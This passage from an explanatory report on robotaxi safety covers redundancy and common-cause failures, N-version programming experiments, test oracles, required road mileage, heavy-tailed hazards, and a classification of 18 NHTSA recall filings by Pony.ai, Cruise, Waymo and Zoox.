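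Fisher also mentioned a trend in robotics towards adding a "monitor" or "governor" that checks each proposed action before the robot takes it. Driving systems that use a small hand-written monitor to check the output of learned components take a similar approach. The monitor is small enough to verify, but it can only reject actions that its own inputs show to be dangerous.

### When a bug is easier than a specification error

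If the specification correctly says that no part of the car's body may come within half a metre of an obstacle, engineers can fix the bumper bug by routine, without debating what the car should have done. They save the failing scene as a test, change the code until the test passes, rerun all the older tests to check that nothing else has broken, and keep the new test for every later release. A specification error may leave them with no failing test, because the tests often contain the same error.

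The routine works much less well for timing faults, because engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure. Suppose one part of the program updates an object's position ten times a second, writing the x value and then, 10 nanoseconds later, the y value. Another part reads the position ten times a second at random moments. About one read in ten million will combine a new x with an old y. This would happen about once in 12 days of continuous driving, so the chance of it happening during a one-hour test is about 0.4%. In a fleet of 3,000 cars driving continuously, it would happen about 260 times a day, mostly without consequence.

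Simulators can hide timing faults. DriveFuzz makes the driving software wait whenever the simulator falls behind, which keeps the test fair, but a real car can't pause the traffic while its computer catches up. This is a reason to doubt the low counts of timing bugs. Garcia and colleagues attributed only six of 499 bugs to concurrency, meaning parts of a program that run at the same time, and took the few reports as a sign that such bugs are rare. But developers may have missed them, or given up on failures they couldn't reproduce.

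A fault that crosses modules may take a long time to find even if the repair is small. Seegers and colleagues point out that what looks like a problem in a truck's driving software may come from a sensor, a delay between modules, a wrong setting or an outside service. They cite Timperley and colleagues' study of 221 robotics bugs, in which failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file.

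The debugging routine works least well on learned components. Shaw and colleagues excluded systems built entirely from machine learning, reasoning that debugging them is mostly general neural network analysis and reveals little about driving. Engineers can retrain a network or use newer methods to adjust only the neurons behind a particular error. They can then check that the network correctly labels the images it previously got wrong, but they usually have no written rule for what it should do with all other images.

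## Why redundancy, data and testing work better on some errors than on others

Engineers use redundancy (a second way to do the same job), data and testing to make a car safer than any one of its parts. The best argument for Shladover's ranking is that these tools work well against glare and erratic children but badly against the makers' own errors. If low sun blinds a camera, lidar can still find the pedestrian, and every winter produces more recordings of snow to train on. But a wrong requirement goes into both the main system and the backup, and often into the training data and tests. Each part of this argument is true to some extent, and fairly simple arithmetic shows how far.

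### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million times. But sometimes one cause defeats several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If p is each sensor's miss rate and c is the share of misses with a common cause, the rate at which both miss is

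cp + ((1 − c)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss | Compared with independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times higher |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 | About 50 times higher |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times higher |

A third sensor barely helps when the sensors' misses share a cause. If 5% of misses are common to all three, adding the third lowers the rate at which all the sensors miss together by less than 2%. The money would be better spent on finding that cause.

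In the bottom row, both channels follow the same wrong specification. If the makers defined a pedestrian as someone who stands or walks, neither channel will report the man lying on the ice, so having a second channel doesn't help.

However, some edge cases also belong in or near the bottom row. A parked van hides a child from the camera and the lidar at once, and heavy snow degrades both. Redundancy therefore supports Shladover's order for glare, which hardly affects radar, but much less for snowstorms and not at all for a child whom no sensor can detect.

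Engineers also can't easily determine the shared fraction. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, warns against multiplying the failure rates of two channels, because a failure in one suggests a difficult case, in which the other is more likely to fail too. He considers it infeasible to measure how strongly the two depend on each other. A list of common mistakes from Philip Koopman's blog, reproduced with Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), includes assuming that different types of perception fail independently.

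### Programs written separately

Unlike two sensors that work by different physics, two copies of a program have the same bugs. To get around this, researchers in the 1970s proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

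*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single set for all the programs might have filtered out faults they shared. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

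Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were mostly subtler than the unshared ones. One unshared fault, an i typed for a j in a list of coordinates, made a program fail 1,297 times. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults appeared in programs from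 both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had used one problem, that none of the programs was longer than about 1,000 lines, and that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

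In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They had 23 language models write a program in each of three programming languages from the same specification, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Programs written in different languages, by models from different companies, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

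Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through them has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer, which reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program made and left those that two shared, roughly as expected from the argument for the ranking. The researchers trace the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.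 The circle requirement seems to have been hard rather than ambiguous, since it was clear enough and the programs got the geometry wrong. But the researchers did find a real ambiguity in how to measure certain angles, although Knight and Leveson believed that the same specification had caused none of the shared faults they examined.

The results probably apply to driving software in a general way. A maker that trains two recognition networks on the same recordings, labelled under the same instructions, should not expect them to fail independently. Voting is also harder to arrange for driving than for a yes-or-no decision. Safe Autonomy points out that if one planner steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, the average of the two paths leads straight into it.

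Even good spare equipment does not help if the rule for switching to it is wrong. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, when two engines stopped because certain tanks had run low on fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, each with a self-checking pair and a backup, for six-fold redundancy. Both computers had faults, and the system chose the one it rated healthier to send out the data, but that computer could not send anything. The backups stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

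Rushby's remedy is to make the second channel so simple that engineers can reasonably believe it has no faults at all. The following then holds, even if difficult cases tend to defeat the main channel:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(second channel has a fault)

Suppose a driving system mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, and its engineers are 99% sure that a small monitor is faultless. Both will fail together in at most one situation in 100,000. But Rushby calls a monitor faultless only if it never has a critical failure in operation, so a program that perfectly implements a wrong requirement does not qualify. His method can therefore protect a car against bugs in a large driving program only if the small monitor's specification is right.

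### What a test can compare

Every test relies on a test oracle to judge the result. Knight and Leveson used the gold program as their oracle and acknowledged that a fault common to all 28 versions would have gone unnoticed.

A test derived from the specification cannot reveal that the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification allows a taxi to drive past a parked fire engine at 25 mph, which is too fast if a firefighter steps out from behind it. The tester sets up a parked fire engine, records the taxi driving past at 24 mph, and marks the test as passed. A million simulated runs with different weather and fire engines will pass as well. If the specified limit is instead 10 mph and a bug makes the taxi go 24, the first run exposes the bug. This is the strongest argument for counting specification errors among the hardest, but it also suggests that coding bugs don't belong in that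 group.

Testing can reveal errors in a specification if the oracle, the rule for judging whether the car behaved correctly, doesn't depend on that specification. A collision is bad whatever the makers specified, so DriveFuzz was able to find missing features by checking for collisions. Traffic law, complaints and reports of near misses can also provide evidence that a specification is wrong. These checks tend to be crude, though, and a taxi that passes the fire engine at 24 mph will satisfy most of them if nobody steps out.

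An oracle for learned driving software is hard to write because there are usually many acceptable ways to drive through a scene. The tester needs a program that judges whether each response was good enough, and Safe Autonomy considers that program itself safety-critical. It adds that a car can pass a test by luck, for instance when a planner that picks paths partly at random happens to avoid a pedestrian the car never detected.

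Testers may also vary the wrong things. Safe Autonomy gives the hypothetical example of a system that uses shirt colour to predict whether someone will step into the road, because it has learned accidental patterns in its training data. Testers planning for children on crossings will vary the child's size, the clothing and the weather, but they may never think to check whether a red shirt changes the prediction.

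Software can now invent test scenes as well as run them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) gives a language model the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings. The model proposes scenes, a second model criticises them, a simulator runs them, and the results guide the next round. The aim is to find what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios, dangerous situations that the engineers have not thought of. The method is well suited to finding scenes in which a system breaks its requirements. It is less obviously suited to finding missing requirements, although the description of the surroundings might suggest some. The critic is a separate model, but the experiment with coding agents gives reason to doubt that two language models will overlook different things.

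Testing works well on edge cases that engineers already know about. On a test track, they can run a child-sized dummy out from behind a van as often as they like. But if they repair the software until it passes a fixed set of tests, they remove only the bugs that those tests can find. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, and it applies as much to edge cases such as glare as to coding errors.

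### How many clean miles are enough

Testing on real roads avoids the oracle problem for the worst failures, since a death counts as a failure even if the specification allowed the behavior that caused it. But it requires many miles of driving.

If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a fleet needs a clean run so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

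(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials with no failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars have a death rate below the American figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death happened along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet around 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

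Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would give companies good evidence about injuries long before they have any about deaths.

The calculation covers every kind of failure, including specification errors, but only for the conditions in which the fleet drove and the software it was using. Engineers who keep changing the software lose much of the benefit. In aviation, operating a machine and repairing each problem as it appears is called "fly-fix-fly". Safe Autonomy argues that a company relying on road miles alone must reset its count to zero after every repair, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 458 days to cover 275 million miles, and the company would probably replace the software several times in that period. Careful analysis of a change can justify keeping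 some of the earlier evidence, but a retrained network is hard to analyse in this way.

Test driving also can't establish whether two safeguards are independent, at least when the required failure rate is extremely low. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached that conclusion for separately written programs. By Rushby's figures, testing aircraft software to a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take 114,000 years.

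### Ten kinds of trouble or ten thousand

More driving also gives engineers examples they can use to repair and retrain the system. How much this helps depends on how many different kinds of dangerous event there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows this with an imaginary billion-mile test.

Suppose two fleets each have one hazardous event per million miles. The first fleet has ten kinds of event and the second has 10,000, all equally rare. Each fleet drives 100 million miles and so has about 100 events, and its engineers perfectly repair every kind they meet.

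| | 10 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between events of one particular kind | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Expected events of each kind in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds met | Almost certainly all | About 100, or 1% |
| Hazardous events per million miles after the repairs | Close to 0 | 0.99 |

The first fleet becomes almost perfectly safe, while the second improves by 1%. The two looked identical at the start because both had the same number of events per mile. The second would need to drive about 7 billion miles to encounter half of its 10,000 kinds of event. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very many rare kinds of event together account for much of the risk.

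Real traffic is presumably a mixture. If ten common kinds cause half of the events and 10,000 rare kinds cause the other half, the first 100 million miles of driving and repairing cut the rate nearly in half, and then progress almost stops. A company could easily expect the early improvement to continue. Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls this limit a "ceiling". Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides from the same year, and nobody seems to have measured the real tail for a robotaxi fleet.

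The heavy tail is a good reason to distrust road testing, but it does not support Shladover's order, because it applies to glare and children as well. Rushby's slides for a talk, *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, mention a fairly small dataset of pedestrian accidents in which 26 scenarios covered half of the accidents and the other half needed 5,287. On average, each scenario in the second group was about 200 times rarer than one in the first. A child chasing a ball is probably one of the common scenarios, but a child in a cardboard robot costume who sits down in the road at dusk is so rare that engineers can't collect many recordings of it.

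Koopman's definitions make the two halves of the ranking hard to separate. Safe Autonomy gives an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road as an example of a "corner case", a rare combination of ordinary things. The combination becomes an edge case only if the system needs special design work to handle it. On this view, a situation is an edge case because it unexpectedly triggers a defect in the requirements, the design or the code. If that is right, every item in the tail is an engineering error that has not yet been triggered.

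In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman has since become more pessimistic about collecting data. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training recordings included neither rain nor construction zones. More recordings can fix a gap like that once somebody notices it. But he argues that combinations of ordinary things are practically endless. A system may have been trained on thousands of people, poles and signs, but a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign means something different from a worker holding a stop sign on a pole. He thinks that catching enough edge cases to make the risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

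He thinks the companies have already given up on catching them all, which is why they employ remote assistants. A person is a valuable backup because people and driving software tend to fail in different ways. But in these services the car usually has to request help first, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for, so the car may never send the request.

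### Where software failures began

Older evidence from other industries suggests that problems with requirements cause a large share of serious software failures. In the most cited study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 87 errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. She traced them mainly to inadequate requirements.

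The sample of 209 errors is a decent size, but it comes from only two projects, both with unusually careful engineering. The teams found the errors during integration and system testing, before flight. Testing did expose these requirements errors, which counts slightly against the ranking. Presumably the testers compared the software with more than its written requirements. The sample does not include errors that testing missed.

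The UK Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for workplace safety, looked at failures that had already caused incidents. Its study *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, covered 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It put the primary cause of each at one stage of the system's life:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
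| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The regulator warned against generalising from so few cases. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share for specification could be between about 29% and 60%. The systems involved controlled plant and machinery, some had little software, and none had to recognise a child. The second row may matter more for robotaxis than the first, because a fleet that gets new software every few weeks is always in the stage after commissioning.

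The most extreme figure comes from aviation, where Rushby said in 2013 that every aircraft incident due to software stemmed from flawed requirements rather than a coding defect, though he added that this might not hold in other fields. This is probably because aviation's rules force developers to check code against requirements extremely thoroughly, which removes most bugs but leaves errors in the requirements. A high share of requirements errors can therefore mean that an industry is good at eliminating bugs. The open-source driving projects described earlier had plenty of ordinary bugs, so a robotaxi company should not assume that its failures will follow the aviation pattern.

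All these figures are counts of how often a cause appeared, not measures of how hard it was to prevent. They also have no category for glare or a running child, so they can't show that specification errors are harder to deal with than edge cases. They do support separating specification errors from coding bugs, which Shladover listed together.

### Repairing the whole fleet

Engineers can remove the makers' errors from every car at once, whereas they can't remove bad weather. A driver who learns to slow down near a school changes only his own driving, while engineers can in principle make the same change to a whole fleet overnight. Engineers were doing something similar with spacecraft long before robotaxis. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied seven spacecraft whose software requirements had changed after launch because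 of problems in flight. In a later article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), they argued that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment.

Updating the software in a fleet of cars can take much longer than a night. Cruise updated its software within two days of the bus crash, but Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus update across the fleet and about seven weeks to install its hand-signal update. Most of the delay usually comes earlier, while engineers find the fault. In the imaginary fleet that drives 600,000 miles a day, a fault that occurs once in a million miles appears within about two days. If the company needs 30 days to recognise the fault, repair it and install the update, about 18 such events happen in the meantime. A fault that occurs once in a billion miles takes four and a half years on average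 to appear, so quick repairs do little to prevent the first death from a very rare fault.

A repair can also fail or do damage. If one repair in five introduces a new fault, engineers need about 125 repairs to remove 100 faults. Koopman warns that retraining learned software may not correct its behaviour. He suspects that finding the new examples that would change an unwanted behaviour is particularly laborious when a system is trained as a single network, from camera images to steering. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update, although a failed repair is only one possible reason.

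Because the cars in a fleet are identical, a company can repair a fault in all of them, but one fault can also affect all of them. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, the cars can all make the same mistake on the same morning if they meet its trigger together. Safe Autonomy gives clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes as examples of such triggers. A company that counts on repairing a fault after the first small loss may find that the first loss involves hundreds of cars.

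### Limiting a fault that nobody understands yet

A company can often contain a fault before it knows the cause. Waymo took its cars off freeways and did not first need to know whether recognition or priorities had sent them between the cones. It also restricted driving where floods were likely while it worked on a permanent remedy. This weakens one of the better arguments for the ranking, that operating limits work against snow but not against an unknown bug. Limits can work against a bug whose cause is unknown, as long as someone has noticed where or when it occurs.

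Some faults aren't tied to particular places or weather. If a failure depends on two messages arriving within a few nanoseconds of each other, engineers can't predict it from a map or a weather forecast, and the only useful limits are on how many cars drive and how far.

Aircraft makers use this kind of limit when they bring a new type into service gradually. Rushby explains that a new aircraft needs to be convincingly safe only for its first six months, when few of them are flying. If those months go well, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six, and if they go badly, the authorities can ground it, as they did with the Boeing 787. The chance that a fleet gets through n flights, or n miles, without a failure is

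P(no failure) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

where q is the probability that the system has no serious fault and f is the chance of failure per flight or mile if it does have one. The first term stays the same however far the fleet travels, so strong prior confidence in the engineering is extremely valuable. According to Rushby, if q is above 0.9, a clean record can support useful predictions for up to about ten times the distance already covered.

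A fleet with that much prior confidence could grow from a million miles to a billion in three steps. Rushby thinks that without it, 100,000 clean kilometres give only modest confidence in the next 100,000, and a fleet that doubles its mileage each time needs ten steps instead of three. Robotaxis are probably closer to the slower schedule, because their learned parts make a high q hard to justify. Rushby finds it hard to see how assurance for such parts can get much beyond collecting miles.

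## What crash and recall records say about the ranking

When a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, American law requires it to report the defect to NHTSA. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update. Between March 2022 and November 2026, Pony.ai, Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed 18 such recalls. Five of the filings point mainly to conditions outside the car and six to errors by the makers. The other seven list several kinds of failure or give too little detail to classify. This count is a weak test of Shladover's ranking, partly because most of the companies did not state a cause.

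### Sorting the recalls

The only clear coding bug was in a test car. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) describes a diagnostic check that compared two records of the car's location and reported a mismatch because of a harmless rounding error. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 can come out as 0.30000000000000004, and a check for exact equality with 0.3 will fail. Pony.ai did not say exactly how its check compared the numbers. The check shut down the driving system while the car was moving, and less than two and a half seconds later the car hit a street sign. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening. The case also raises a design question, because someone had decided that a failed location check should shut down the driving system.

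Five filings fit best under edge cases and perception limits. Three of them involve wrong predictions about other vehicles, which break an assumption about the world:

- Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) concerns the left-turn crash described earlier, in which the robotaxi expected a speeding car in a right-turn lane to turn right.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane.
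- According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), its cars could be too confident, at over 40 mph, that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would keep going.

The other two involve detection. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) followed an incident in which an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that a stopped or nearly stopped car could lose track of a person lying right next to it. Nineteen months before the incident, a Cruise car had dragged a woman in San Francisco. Cruise issued a recall, but Zoox had not ruled out a similar failure in its own cars. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a robotaxi that drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke.

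Four recalls seem to stem from system design errors. Two are the Cruise recalls discussed earlier, over the articulated bus (Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023)) and over pulling over with a person under the car (Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023)). The third is Waymo's recall over the hidden police officer. In the fourth, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. This could happen only because the pole stood within the road with no hard edge around it on the map, the perception system had given it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Waymo's own map specifications called for the missing edge, so an error in the map data was part of the cause.

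Waymo's school-bus recall is the only one that mainly supports a specification error, and that case also involved an interaction between components.

The remaining filings are harder to classify. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) attributes unexpected braking to wrong predictions, reduced sensor precision at close range, or a mistaken reaction to something ahead. *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025) describes a Zoox recall with a similar trigger, a motorcyclist coming up fast from behind, but gives no cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with gates and chains to how the system detected them or how it responded, without specifying which. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes unnecessary lane-line crossings to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and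 clumsy attempts to avoid blocking junctions.

| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Defect | Kind of failure the filing supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | Pony.ai | 3 | Rounding error shut the system down | Coding bug |
| Aug 2022 | Cruise | 80 | Stopped during a left turn | Edge case (prediction) |
| Apr 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Misjudged an articulated bus | System design error |
| Nov 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Pulled over after hitting a pedestrian | System design error |
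| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Misjudged a towed pickup | Edge case (prediction) |
| Jun 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Hit a utility pole | System design error |
| Aug 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Braked unexpectedly | Several |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Braked hard unexpectedly | Not disclosed |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Misjudged a car leaving a driveway | Edge case (prediction) |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Not disclosed |
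| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Lost track of a person lying beside the car | Perception limit |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Specification error |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines near junctions | Several |
| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floods | Not disclosed |
| Jul 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Not disclosed |
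| Jul 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Did not detect heavy smoke | Perception limit |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Not disclosed |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Moved after losing sight of a police officer | System design error |

The table leaves out a recall by Avride, another developer. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) describes 223 vehicles that might change lanes without yielding, but Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) reports that the vehicles always had someone on board who could take over.

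Several of the labels are debatable. If the articulated bus counts as a wrong prediction instead of a design error, the tally becomes six cases attributed to the outside world and five to the makers. The vehicle numbers don't help rank the causes either, because they mostly reflect the size of the company's fleet at the time.

### What the recalls leave out

None of the 18 recalls is about snow or glare, but that doesn't show these conditions are manageable, because a company that suspends its fleet in a snowstorm has no snow crashes to report. Weather appears in the recalls mainly when this kind of avoidance fails. For example, Zoox had measures to keep its cars away from active fires, but one car drove into the smoke at a fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones.

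In at least 11 of the 18 filings, the field for the cause is blank or marked "not reported". These include all four from Cruise and all six that Waymo submitted up to July 2026. Zoox filled in the field three times in 2025, but two of those entries mostly repeated the description of the defect. A wrong prediction may come from too little training data, a badly chosen threshold or an ordinary bug, and companies usually don't state which in their filings. One coding bug in 18 recalls is therefore weak evidence that such bugs are rare on the road.

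A recall can also address a different problem from the one that worried the regulator. In October 2023, NHTSA began to investigate whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. It closed the investigation after Cruise recalled its software because of how the car behaved after a collision. The recall list therefore has no entry for the original concern, which is much closer to a question of specification.

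Regulatory pressure also affects the number of recalls. Pony.ai filed a recall a week after NHTSA told it that its system had a defect, and Cruise filed its braking recall after NHTSA requested one to close an investigation. A company under less regulatory pressure may fix the same fault without filing a recall.

Companies sometimes have little evidence for their usual claim that these events are rare. Cruise pointed out that its left-turn crash was the only such incident in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With a single event, the true rate could be between about one in 22,000 turns and one in 4.9 million (a 95% confidence interval). A large robotaxi fleet might make 22,000 such turns in a day, so at the higher rate it would average about one such crash a day.

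NHTSA has also objected to the label "edge case". It wrote to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), and *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the agency called failures at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and not an edge case. ISO 21448 uses that term for both poor performance and gaps in the specification, so we can't tell from it which half of Shladover's ranking such failures belong to. But NHTSA is rejecting the idea that a fire in a city street is too unusual for a maker to have planned for.

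### How long the repairs took

Dates in the filings give a rough measure of how hard each kind of failure was to fix. For the five recalls classed as edge cases or perception limits, the company updated its fleet 9 to 33 days after the incident, with a median of 25. The five fixes for makers' errors had a shorter median, 16 days, but a much wider range. Pony.ai took one day, Cruise two days for the bus, and Waymo 16 days for the pole, 56 for the school buses and 182 for the hidden officer. These five exclude Cruise's pedestrian recall, after which the company never returned its driverless fleet to service.

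Some of the longest repairs were for failures with several possible causes. Waymo's cars had 16 known collisions with gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, and the final update reached the whole fleet only at the end of that period. Zoox counted 62 unnecessary lane crossings in just over three months. Its first update dealt with only some of them, and Zoox finished the second update 115 days after the first incident.

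Waymo's cars have kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes even after software updates meant to fix these problems. Both problems involve traffic rules, and at least the first began with a wrong priority. These repeated failures support Shladover's pessimism about specification errors more than the tally does. The record doesn't similarly support putting coding bugs in the same group, since the one clear example took a day to fix.

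### Does perception dominate?

The recalls only partly support Cummings's statement that most problems occur at the perception layer. Seven of the 18 filings, fewer than half, mention detection or recognition as at least a possible cause, and six mention prediction.

Besides recalls, the public record includes crash and disengagement reports. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving systems (*Summary Report*, 2022). California has also long required companies that test with a human operator to report disengagements, in which the operator takes over or the system gives up control because of a failure or a safety concern. *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis* (Cummings and Bauchwitz) uses data on self-driving cars to look for the areas that most need research.

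Disengagement data is biased in a way that matters for her claim, because a company can record the visible symptom instead of the underlying fault. If a test car drifts towards a parked van and the operator grabs the wheel, the company might record a perception problem because the van was in the wrong place on the car's display, although the real fault could have been a late message or a bad calibration file. The company chooses the wording, and outsiders can't replay the event to check.

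Specification errors are especially likely to be missing from disengagement reports. An operator who knows that the car is supposed to roll slowly through an empty junction has no reason to intervene when it does, so Tesla's rolling stops would have produced few disengagements even with a trained operator in every car. Perception failures often look wrong to anyone in the driver's seat. If the two kinds of error were equally common but operators intervened in 80% of perception failures and 10% of specification errors, the reports would show eight times as many perception failures as specification errors.

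The number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the operators are and how difficult the routes are. Cars with nobody inside have no operator to take over, so the driving that matters most commercially produces no disengagement reports. Disengagements can therefore show that perception often causes trouble in testing, but not that it causes more trouble than wrong requirements do.

### Crashes at dawn and dusk

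The most direct crash evidence against treating glare as manageable comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida. They examined about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Cars with automated driving systems did better than human-driven vehicles in most comparable situations, but their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

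Many readers would take the first figure to mean that a self-driving car is five times as likely as a human driver to crash at dusk. The method can't show that, because a case-control study starts from crashes and not from miles driven. It compares the mix of crashes in the two groups. Suppose human-driven and self-driving cars cover the same distance, with these results:

| | Crashes in daylight | Crashes at dawn or dusk |
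|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 105 | 5 |
| Self-driving | 20 | 5 |

The odds ratio is (5/20) / (5/105) = 5.25, although the two groups crashed equally often at dawn and dusk. The self-driving cars lost their advantage in poor light but were no worse than people. The same ratio could arise if the self-driving cars did crash more often than people at dusk, or if test fleets spent more of their time on the road then.

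Matching similar crashes removes some other differences between the groups, but it can't make up for the missing mileage data. Dawn and dusk are short, so the estimate depends on relatively few crashes. Because the data ends in 2022, before driverless services were large, many of the cars had a human operator and older sensors.

Still, the result agrees with the simulator experiment by Vassilev and colleagues, in which low sun was among the worst conditions for recognising a stop sign. Together they make it plausible that a self-driving car's advantage over human drivers shrinks when the sun is low. Waymo's later comparisons sort crashes by type and severity, not by light, so they can't confirm this or rule it out.

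### Waymo's injury record

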